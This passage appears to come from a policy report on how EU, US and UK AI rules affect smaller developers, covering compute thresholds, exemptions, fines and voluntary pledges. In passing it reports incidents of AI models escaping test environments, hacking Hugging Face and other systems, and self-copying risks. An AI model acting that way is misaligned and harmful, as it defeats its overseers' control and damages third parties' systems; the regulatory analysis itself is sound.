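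It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened. The law exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing (quoted from Euronews in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). But an unnamed Commission official said the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the European market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the OpenAI incident also affected customers in the EU.

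A company that signs the code may have promised more about testing than the Act strictly requires. Samwald and colleagues made the code's risk management cover a model's whole life, including development before release, and their security measures include isolated test environments to stop models from copying themselves to outside systems. The Commission's power to fine comes from the Act, so breaking a promise under the code would not settle whether the Commission can fine the firm. The breach would, however, make it harder for the firm to cite the code as proof that it had managed its risks properly.

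These cases show that signatories can still face regulatory scrutiny. Signing may benefit them in other ways, because the Commission promised them an easier way to prove compliance and possibly lower fines, though never immunity. The cases don't show whether signatories receive fewer requests than other firms. Virkkunen said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, which suggests that the Commission chose recipients more for their models' capability than for whether they had signed.

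Smaller developers can draw only limited practical lessons from this. Their models are less likely to attract this kind of attention, and the publicly reported cases so far concern two frontier labs with large legal teams. A reduced fine would be the easiest benefit to measure, but it remains untested. By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against either company.

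## European thresholds, guidelines and concessions for small firms

The code's heaviest commitments apply to a small number of very capable models, which the AI Act identifies mainly by the computing power used to train them. This classification does not depend on a firm's revenue or headcount, whereas some American state laws also set revenue thresholds. The Act's definition of a "provider" has no minimum size either. It includes an individual who offers a model under their own name for free, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law.

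Small firms also get other relief, including an open-source exemption, simpler procedures and lower caps on some fines. Most of it helps firms that build on other companies' models, and a small firm that trains its own model gets much less.

### The two compute thresholds

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP (individual arithmetic operations) to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that took 10^24 FLOP but can only transcribe speech or play chess isn't general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold may be. The Commission calls computing power an imperfect proxy for capability, but chose it because developers can estimate it fairly easily.

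By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with one billion parameters therefore reaches the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs €2 an hour, training costs about €140,000. Many small companies could afford that, so the threshold doesn't exempt them as a group.

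The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk. A training run of that size on the same chips would cost about €14 million, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments. Few small businesses could pay for it, but a well-funded start-up could, and the price falls as chips improve. The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that it must adjust this threshold when technological developments make that necessary.

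| Developer | Technical documentation | Copyright policy and training summary | Risk assessment, security and incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of a general-purpose model without systemic risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same maker, if the open-source exemption applies | No | Yes | No |
| Maker of a model with systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Downstream modifier above the one-third threshold, ordinary base model | For the change only | For the new data only | No |
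| Downstream modifier above the one-third threshold, base model with systemic risk | At least for the change | At least for the new data | Yes |
| Application builder or lighter modifier | No | No | No |

The table leaves out any duties that an application builder has for its own product.

A developer that expects to pass 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, sometimes before training begins. It may argue that its model is not among the most advanced. This could help a mid-sized developer, because the Act's standard is the best models available, which keep improving. A firm whose model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP but performs well below the frontier could support its case with benchmark results.

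The firm has to prove its case, however, and can't rely on its safeguards to do so. Its duties continue while the Commission decides, so a developer that eventually wins may already have paid for part of a risk programme it didn't need.

The rules for counting computing power favor firms that build on leading developers' work. A firm may train a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation, without counting the computing power used to train the larger model. It can also leave out the computation used to produce publicly available synthetic training data. If it generates synthetic data privately, it must count that computation, including what it used for samples it discards.

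### The one-third rule

A downstream modifier normally becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For example, training a base model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold for modifying it is about 10^24 FLOP. A modifier would reach that threshold by training the model on about 3.3 trillion more tokens.

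If a firm modifying a model can't be expected to know how much compute was used to train the original, and can't estimate it, the guidelines instead use a third of the general-purpose threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. In this example the fallback is thirty times stricter, and the firm reaches it after training on about 110 billion tokens. For a base model with systemic risk, the fallback is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

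| Computing power behind the base model | Threshold if the modifier knows it | Fallback | How much stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 | No difference |
| 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 30 times |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP, systemic risk | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 times |

Ordinary fine-tuning stays far below all these thresholds. Training the 50-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of company documents takes about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the fallback. The European Commission says that modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances". In its guidelines, it says that few modifications may meet the test now, but that the number may grow as firms use more computing power to modify models. The Commission gives no figures for either point.

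The fallback matters more to firms that adapt models heavily. Suppose a company trains the same base model on 500 billion tokens in languages that the original handled badly. This takes 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP and costs about €210,000 on the chips described above. That is only 5% of the computing power used to train the original, so the company has no duties as a model provider if it knows the original figure. If it can't find out, the fallback applies, and the company becomes a provider because it has used more than four times the fallback amount.

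The Act doesn't clearly require makers to give modifiers the computing figure they need. According to the European Commission's summary, a maker records computational resources in the documentation it keeps for the authorities. What it must give to firms building on the model includes the architecture, parameters and origin of the training data, but not computing power. Makers covered by the open-source exemption don't have to produce either set of documents, although their models are the easiest to modify.

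A firm can sometimes work out the figure from the number of parameters, which can be found in a downloadable model, and the number of training tokens, which many developers announce. The European Commission accepts estimates that the firm believes to be accurate within 30%. The firm can also choose a base model whose maker publishes the figure, so makers that want others to build on their models have a reason to disclose it. A lab that wanted to discourage modification could withhold the figure.

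The duties of a developer whose modification crosses the threshold depend on the base model. If it is an ordinary model, the duties cover only the modification. If it is a systemic-risk model, the developer must notify the Commission and take on the full duties of risk assessment and security. The Commission reasons that the original maker can't foresee how such a large change will affect the risk.

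Firms that fine-tune a model through a lab's online service may avoid the problem altogether. The Commission decides case by case who made the modification, and an important factor is who controls the model's parameters. The rule may therefore burden these firms less than a company that downloads a model and runs it itself.

### The open-source exemption

A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for firms building on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't need a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of its training data, because releasing a model doesn't reveal what it was trained on. None of these exemptions apply if the model poses systemic risk.

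To qualify, the maker must publish the parameters, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must allow anyone to obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. A model doesn't qualify if its licence bans commercial use or requires large users to obtain a separate licence. The maker may restrict dangerous uses if the limits are proportionate and don't discriminate.

The European Commission also requires that the maker not charge for the model, and it interprets charging broadly. The exemption doesn't apply if researchers use the model free but businesses pay, or if users have to buy support. It also doesn't apply if the model is available only on the maker's website and the site charges for access or shows paid advertisements. Collecting personal data in exchange for access generally counts as payment, unless the data are used only to keep the model secure.

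A developer may sell optional support, extensions or a premium version with more features, as long as the basic model remains free and usable. Transactions between microenterprises, the smallest category of European business, don't count as charging.

The test is probably easier for a large company to pass. A cloud provider can give its model away and earn money when customers rent its servers. A ten-person developer may have nothing to sell except the model, and an obvious way to make money from it is a licence that is free for universities but charges businesses. A developer that does this must produce the documentation that the cloud provider can skip. It could avoid that work by selling support instead, but it would have to change its business.

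### Concessions in the safety chapter

The code's safety and security chapter contains several concessions for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-caps (SMCs), the next size up. In recital (h), Samwald and colleagues make a general statement about simpler routes to compliance and add that small firms may be exempt from some reporting. The statement doesn't by itself remove any commitment.

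The specific concessions mostly concern management and reporting. A small signatory may put less detail in its report on each model, to the extent its size requires. Measure 8.1 also describes a simpler division of responsibilities, which the AI Office will presume sufficient if it suits the model's risks.

| Task | Larger signatory | SME or SMC |
|---|---|---|
| Overseeing risk management | A board committee or independent body | Mainly one board member |
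| Supporting and monitoring it | An executive who does not also run research or product development | An executive, with no stated ban on also running those areas |
| Checking that it works | An audit head or similar, with an internal audit function or equivalent | Periodic reviews by the board |

These changes could save a small firm several senior salaries, but they don't make testing cheaper. The standards for testers' qualifications, time and computing budgets are the same for every signatory. The AI Office "may provide support or resources" for outside evaluations but doesn't have to.

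Few ordinary small businesses make systemic-risk models, so few will use these concessions. But the legal definition of an SME also covers some companies that most people wouldn't call small. An SME has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. A lab with 200 staff, €20 million in sales and €1 billion from investors could qualify if it isn't tied to a larger company.

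Another provision may help developers behind the frontier more, although it doesn't mention size. It exempts a model from the security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. Protecting such a model from theft has little benefit, because a thief could get a better one for free. The exemption will cover more developers as downloadable models improve.

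#### Firms with an earlier model

The exemption from outside testing for "similarly safe or safer" models also favours established developers. A reference model must normally have completed the code's full assessment, and the AI Office must have received the report. But a model that was on the market before the code appeared can qualify without that assessment if the firm knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

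After release, the exemption also spares the developer from giving outside evaluators free access to the new model for monitoring the risk in question. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer does not have to update the model's report every six months either.

Suppose an outside evaluation costs €200,000. An established lab releases a flagship model and four less capable ones that all count as systemic-risk models. If the four are exempt from their own evaluations by comparison with the flagship, the lab pays for one evaluation, or €40,000 per model, while a newcomer with a single model pays the full €200,000.

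The advantage is limited because a lab can't use the exemption for a stronger flagship model, and because a newcomer can also go without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. The search could be a public call open for 20 working days, for example. A newcomer that goes without evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

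The Act's timetable helps established firms in a similar way. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while newer ones had to comply from their release. The European Commission promised "particular consideration" to firms releasing their first systemic-risk model, but didn't offer them the same two years.

### The fine ceiling and the Digital Omnibus

Article 101 of the Act caps fines for model makers at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies to firms with turnover below €500 million.

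Small firms have a different rule for AI systems, the finished products that people use. Article 99 sets the fines for these systems. Many breaches carry the same 3% or €15 million, but Article 99(6) caps an SME's fine at whichever amount is lower. The table compares the two ceilings, assuming the first two firms are SMEs and the third is an SMC.

| Annual turnover | Ceiling for a model maker | Share of turnover | Ceiling for most breaches of the AI-system rules |
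|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €15 million | 150% | €0.3 million |
| €50 million | €15 million | 30% | €1.5 million |
| €150 million | €15 million | 10% | €4.5 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | 3% | €15 million |
| €10 billion | €300 million | 3% | €300 million |

The relief doesn't apply to model makers, because Article 99(6) covers only fines under Article 99. A company with €10 million in turnover therefore faces a maximum fine fifty times as high for a breach involving its model as for a breach involving a product. The higher maximum also applies to a modifier that becomes a provider because it can't find out how much computing power went into its base model.

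These are maximums, and Article 101 requires the Commission to respect proportionality. A fine of 150% of turnover would be hard to defend for anything but an extreme breach. Still, the firm's lawyers and investors have to consider the maximum, and small model makers lack the certainty that the law gives small product makers.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments to simplify the AI Act. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and extends several SME concessions to SMCs, including the lower cap on many Article 99 fines. According to its recitals, growing companies would otherwise face the rules for large enterprises as soon as they cease to be SMEs.

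The law did not change Article 101 or the articles that set out model makers' duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's alert on the political agreement, says that all three EU institutions supported extending the concessions to SMCs. The concessions it lists, such as simpler documentation and proportionate quality management, come from the rules on high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as recruitment or medical care. The Omnibus therefore gives more help to a mid-sized company that sells recruitment software than to a company of the same size that trains a general-purpose model.

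In one amendment, the European Union removed the Commission's power to give the code of practice general validity by a formal act, so the code can no longer become binding on non-signatories in that way. According to the recitals, such approval is unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect. A small developer that prefers to prove compliance by its own methods now has less reason to fear that the code will become compulsory.

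### What application builders gain

Application builders benefit from some of model makers' duties. Makers must give them documentation without waiting for a request. According to the European Commission, this covers the model's intended tasks, technical specifications, integration instructions and information about the training data. Without it, each builder would have to test the model or guess at these details.

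Producing the documentation costs about the same however many customers use it. If it costs €100,000, a lab with 100,000 business customers spends €1 per customer, while a small model maker with 50 customers spends €2,000. A duty that helps small application builders can therefore put small model makers at a disadvantage, which may leave those builders with fewer suppliers.

An application builder can also complain to the AI Office if it believes a model maker has broken the Act. The builder must give reasons and supporting information. This costs far less than a lawsuit, but the builder may hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on. A complaint is also of little use against a maker that provides no documentation because the open-source exemption covers it, since that maker has broken no rule.

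The Omnibus gives builders of high-risk systems more leverage. A company that supplies a model for such a system must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help it will provide. Breaches of this duty can now lead to fines. The exemption for free open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose models. But the Omnibus also postponed most of the high-risk rules, including this duty, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

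*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Act's support for small firms turns apparent burdens into advantages. Two of its four authors work for the online classifieds group Adevinta. One of its main examples is the regulatory sandbox, where a firm develops and tests a product under supervision and avoids fines if it follows the agreed plan. The authors expected every member state to have a sandbox by August 2026, but the Omnibus moved that deadline to August 2027. The Omnibus also allows the AI Office to open an EU-wide sandbox, with priority for SMEs and SMCs, for products whose makers also trained the underlying model. That sandbox could help a small model maker with its product but wouldn't suspend its duties for the model.

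### What compliance costs

The best-known compliance cost estimates are a poor guide to what model makers pay. *Red Teaming AI Policy* repeats two of them, €400,000 and 17%, which match figures from 2021, when the proposed Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The 17% was the upper estimate in a study for the Commission by the consultancies ICF and Wavestone and the Centre for European Policy Studies. It applied to high-risk systems and assumed that a firm had none of the required measures in place. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, used the study to estimate that a business with €10 million in turnover could spend up to €400,000 on compliance for a high-risk system.

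The European Union said in the Omnibus that high-risk systems needed more time because delays to standards and national authorities had made the burden "heavier than expected". It did not estimate the cost of that burden.

The European Commission's guidelines indicate that a firm can write one copyright policy for all its models but must prepare separate documentation and a training summary for each. Suppose the policy costs €60,000 and the documents cost €20,000 per model. A firm with one model would pay €80,000, and a lab with thirty would pay €660,000, or €22,000 per model. If their revenues are €10 million and €10 billion, the small firm would spend 0.8% of its revenue and the lab less than 0.01%.

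## The White House accord of 2026: a pledge signed by six large companies

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. President Trump opposes new AI safety rules and has said the companies should police themselves. On 29 September 2026, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.

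The accord is a pledge, so unlike the European code, it does not help signatories prove that they obey the law. It could still cost firms money, including firms that never signed it.

### Four layers of control

The accord is one page of text followed by a page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up. In the first, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This includes ensuring that models don't hack into other systems, as models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently done during testing. The other three layers check that the first one works.

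The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some when they met the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 3 December. The dates below come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | What the companies promised in September | What they added in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models and keep them out of systems they shouldn't enter | A plan and timeline by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
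| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Team formed by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other layers and oversee repairs | A meeting to review compliance, if possible by 31 January 2027 |

Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies only "aim to" hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The January standards are "internal", which suggests that each company will write its own. If so, an auditor could find that a lab's controls work as designed without assessing whether the design is strict enough.

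Reports differ on how firm the dates are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the dates binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan describes the pledges as voluntary, which better fits a text with no penalties.

#### What the layers might cost

Among smaller developers, mid-sized firms approaching the frontier have the most reason to watch the accord, because the pledge concerns frontier models. Suppose the four layers cost $5 million a year, with $3 million for the internal team, $1.5 million for the auditor and the rest for the board committee. That would be 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 10% for one that takes in $50 million.

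The real gap is probably wider, because the largest signatories already have much of the structure. Google, Meta and Nvidia are publicly traded, so they have outside auditors and independent board committees for their accounts. A start-up whose board consists of its founders and two investors would have to recruit directors to form an independent committee. The European code lets a small signatory give most of this oversight to one board member. Such a concession is largely unnecessary in the accord while only large companies sign it, but lawmakers who copied the accord would have to consider adding one.

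### Who wrote it and who stayed out

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly came up with the accord and circulated the draft. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) attributes the story to Semafor and Politico, which relied on unnamed sources. Zuckerberg discussed the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, and then with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

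Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed on the accord, but neither company signed it. Both companies have signed the European code, which Meta refused to sign. A company's general attitude to safety commitments therefore doesn't explain which texts it signs. Microsoft and Amazon had a legal reason to sign the European code but no comparable reason to sign the accord. Meta may prefer a text that it wrote and that no regulator enforces.

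The raising-rivals'-costs theory requires that companies be worse off for staying out of the accord, and there is no sign yet that Microsoft or Amazon is. The theory otherwise looks like a good fit, since one of the largest companies in the industry drafted the pledge. Zuckerberg called the text "an accord that the whole industry could come to", so he may want smaller developers to join eventually. They would feel pressure to do so only if regulators, courts or customers began to treat the accord as a standard.

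### How a promise without penalties can cost money

#### Signatories and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC can therefore take action against a company for breaking a promise that no law required it to make.

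In 2012, for example, Google paid $22.5 million over claims that it wouldn't track certain users of Apple's Safari browser. The commission also accused it of falsely claiming to follow a voluntary advertising industry code. Google had to pay because it was already under an order from an earlier case. A company's first deceptive claim more often leads to such an order than to a fine.

The December deadlines make the accord easier to enforce in this way, because it is easy to check whether a lab had hired an auditor by December 31 and hard to prove that it failed to "monitor alignment". A company that told customers it had independent auditors when it had none would be an obvious target for the commission. A company that had only signed the accord would be harder to pursue, because the commission would have to show that the pledge mattered to consumers.

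The commission has not brought such a case over the accord, but it is investigating two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. Walker (2026) reported the inquiry in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* on 30 September, the day after the signing. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the commission confirmed in mid-October that it had issued subpoenas, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that on 26 October the commission also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

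The inquiry began in the summer, so a broken promise under the accord can't have prompted it. The commission is using its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, and its interest in safeguards and privacy policies suggests it may compare what the companies told the public with what they did. It is unknown whether the commission will count the accord among those public statements. Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models, so existing consumer law can be expensive even without a new AI statute.

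*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the commission's chairman also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. He is therefore involved in both the promises and their possible enforcement, which could make him more willing to act on a broken promise or more reluctant to embarrass a project he helps run. In October, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force had told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

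If the commission did enforce the accord, the burden would fall on the six companies that signed, because a company can't break a pledge it hasn't made. A smaller developer would therefore be safer not signing. If it signed to reassure its customers, it would take on the same legal risk as Google with far fewer lawyers to manage it.

#### Outsiders and reasonable care

The accord could affect non-signatories through lawsuits. A person harmed by a product can often sue its maker for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Courts look at what others in the industry do when they decide what was reasonable. If all six signatories hire outside auditors, a lawyer could argue that a developer that didn't sign should have done the same.

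Industry practice is only evidence of reasonable care, though. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although most of the industry didn't use them. By the same logic, the accord isn't a safe harbour for its signatories either, because a court could find them careless even if they had kept every promise.

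American judges have also compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose an outside audit costs $1.5 million and cuts the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. If the accident would cause $200 million in damage, the audit prevents an expected $2 million in damage and is worth buying. If the developer's model could do at most $10 million in damage, the audit prevents an expected $100,000 at most and is not worth buying. The result depends on how dangerous the model is, not on the developer's revenue. Under this test, most smaller developers would be excused, but a small company with a very capable model would not.

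No court is known to have used the accord in this way. OpenAI faces a class action over the escaped agent that hacked Hugging Face, as Duball reported the day after the signing in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But that case alleges a breach of a computer-access law, so the plaintiffs don't need the accord to show what a careful developer would do. Duball also cites Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply to harm done by chatbots. Where the law is that unclear, a judge might find a public list of precautions useful.

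#### Customers and purchasing

A government department or a bank could decide to buy AI only from developers that meet the accord's terms. This would matter more to many smaller developers than the risk of a lawsuit, because they would lose sales immediately. A developer with $50 million in revenue, including $10 million from such customers, would have to weigh those sales against the $5 million yearly cost in the earlier example. If it earned only $3 million from these customers, it would do better to give up the sales, and a signatory could win them.

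This is also conjecture, since no public purchasing rule is known to refer to the accord. Even if such rules appeared, application builders would probably avoid most of the cost, because they could cite their model supplier's audit. That would give them a reason to choose an audited supplier, which would help the signatories.

#### A draft for later rules

According to Mascellino, the signatories accepted in the accord itself that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls this reference vague and thinks it leaves open the possibility of a tougher federal system.

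Congress has not yet written the pledge into law. Duball describes Congress as deadlocked, but LaCasse expects new debates on AI safety once the Democrats take control. Lawmakers in a hurry might well start from a list that the biggest companies have already accepted. A law's effect on smaller developers would then depend on whether Congress limited the duties to large firms, as some American states have done.

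The accord could also acquire some legal weight in Europe. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for safety. Because best practice under the European code depends on what the leading model makers accept, an outside audit the six companies agreed on could become the benchmark for a newcomer that has signed the code. Nobody has reported this happening, but it would require no new law. The meetings also expose the companies to legal risk, because chatbot subscribers have sued several of them over an alleged agreement to slow AI development.

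### Too protective or too weak?

Smaller labs' best-documented complaint about Washington's dealings with the largest companies concerns a voluntary framework separate from this accord. In August 2026, the White House and leading companies agreed that the government can review a new frontier model for up to 30 days before release. The administration decided not to publish the framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, wrote that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed it, and that the public didn't know which models it covered.

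The framework reportedly covers only closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Smaller and open-source labs worry that customers will prefer these models because they look "government-approved". Others told Nolan that leaving out open models could help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

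Some of this criticism applies to the accord, which came out of talks between the government and a few large companies. But anyone can read the accord, and a smaller developer can copy its four layers without asking permission. The accord also doesn't give government approval to any particular model. The entrenchment argument is therefore weaker for the accord than for the review framework, unless purchasers start to treat a signature as evidence of quality.

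Other critics think the accord burdens nobody. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argued that only "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the harm. On this view, the accord protects the companies that signed it from the government more than from their rivals, because a voluntary pledge makes a binding law look less urgent.

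The two complaints are compatible. An accord that places almost no burden on its signatories could still delay a law that would have burdened them heavily, and the delay might also suit smaller developers that the law would have covered. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but stressed that it was only "a start". According to Basu, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

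The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave the accord qualified support. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" and saw a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but said other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. Self-regulation would suit smaller developers if they could choose cheaper methods than the signatories use, but less so if the signatories' methods became the standard and smaller firms had no part in writing it.

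### How companies kept their 2023 promises

The accord had a predecessor under President Biden. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, including Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce. Apple followed in July 2024.

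*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies on specific criteria drawn from the commitments, giving credit for what each company had publicly disclosed about its conduct. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights (a model's parameters), where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

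The scores show that outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its promises. A low score doesn't prove that a company broke them. A firm may guard its model weights carefully and publish nothing about it, partly because details could help an attacker. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

The seven original signatories scored higher on average than the companies that joined later, perhaps because the commitments suited companies whose main business was training advanced models. Those companies already published test results and descriptions of their models, so they could earn credit for work they would have done anyway. Some later signatories mainly sold software to businesses, and a promise about releasing powerful new models fitted them less well. Size explains the difference poorly, since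 Apple and IBM were in the later groups and Inflection, a start-up, was in the first. Wang and colleagues also called for future commitments to take better account of the different roles companies play in supplying AI.

A similar mismatch could arise if smaller developers joined the 2026 accord. A firm that adapts another company's model would have trouble monitoring that model during its original training, because the firm took no part in it.

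The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, by bringing in an outside auditor to check what a company does. But the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so customers and smaller competitors may learn the findings only if the company publishes them. A published audit could save a smaller developer the cost of working out which controls are worth having. Without one, the developer would be able to learn less from the signatories' experience.

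### Two British initiatives

The British government is trying to develop best practice before deciding on formal standards. In September 2026, the prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable AI systems. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, says that it plans to work with developers and others on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards", and that it doesn't want to impose requirements.

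The plan does not yet require anything of anyone. Companies will influence the result, as they did with the European code and the American accord, but the institute has tested frontier models for three years and so depends less on the labs to know what is feasible. If it publishes detailed methods, a mid-sized developer could use them without paying to invent its own. Those methods could become expensive, however, if a later standard were designed for developers with the staff and computing power of a frontier lab.

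The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, are even more general. King Charles had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises policy discussions, ran the talks that followed. LaCasse counts ten principles, including human accountability, caution at the frontier and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens.

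It isn't entirely clear who has committed to the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists these companies and Amazon only as participants who helped develop the text. According to the foundation, the principles aren't meant to prescribe a regulatory system. They have no auditors or deadlines, so a developer of any size can endorse them at almost no cost, and they give a court or customer little to measure a smaller firm against.

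## American state laws: revenue thresholds and recognised frameworks

Several American states now require some of what the White House accord leaves voluntary. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but let each developer write its own. Their revenue thresholds spare small developers most of the work. Texas, and for a time Colorado, chose a design that covers firms of every size and lets them defend themselves by following a recognised framework that somebody else wrote, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Under this design, small developers have to pay to follow the framework if they want the defence.

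### Three laws with the same thresholds

California acted first, with SB 53 in September 2025. The law covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Training with 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million on the chips in the European examples, at $2 per chip-hour.

The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), then divides the developers of these models by size. A "large frontier developer" had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a big company can't avoid this classification by putting its lab in a small subsidiary.

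A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the firm recognises dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased models from theft. The firm reviews the framework every year and publishes its reasons for any material change. It also summarises its risk assessments when it releases a frontier model, and normally reports to the state every three months on the risks of models it uses internally.

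The law doesn't set a minimum standard for the framework, so a developer could limit its costs by promising little. However, anyone can read the promise, and the state can fine the developer for breaking it.

A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has far fewer duties. It must publish seven basic facts with each new model, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and it must report critical safety incidents. It may not mislead people about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who raise the alarm. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The state can fine only large developers, but an employee can sue a smaller one for retaliation.

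A firm that stays below the computing threshold has no obligations under SB 53, whatever its revenue. A firm that modifies another developer's model probably has none either, because the law defines a frontier developer by how much computing power the firm itself used.

New York took longer to reach the same thresholds. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the original RAISE Act of December 2025 classed a developer as large if it had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. The Act also covered smaller models distilled from frontier ones if the computing cost more than $5 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers then replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The governor signed the final version in March 2026.

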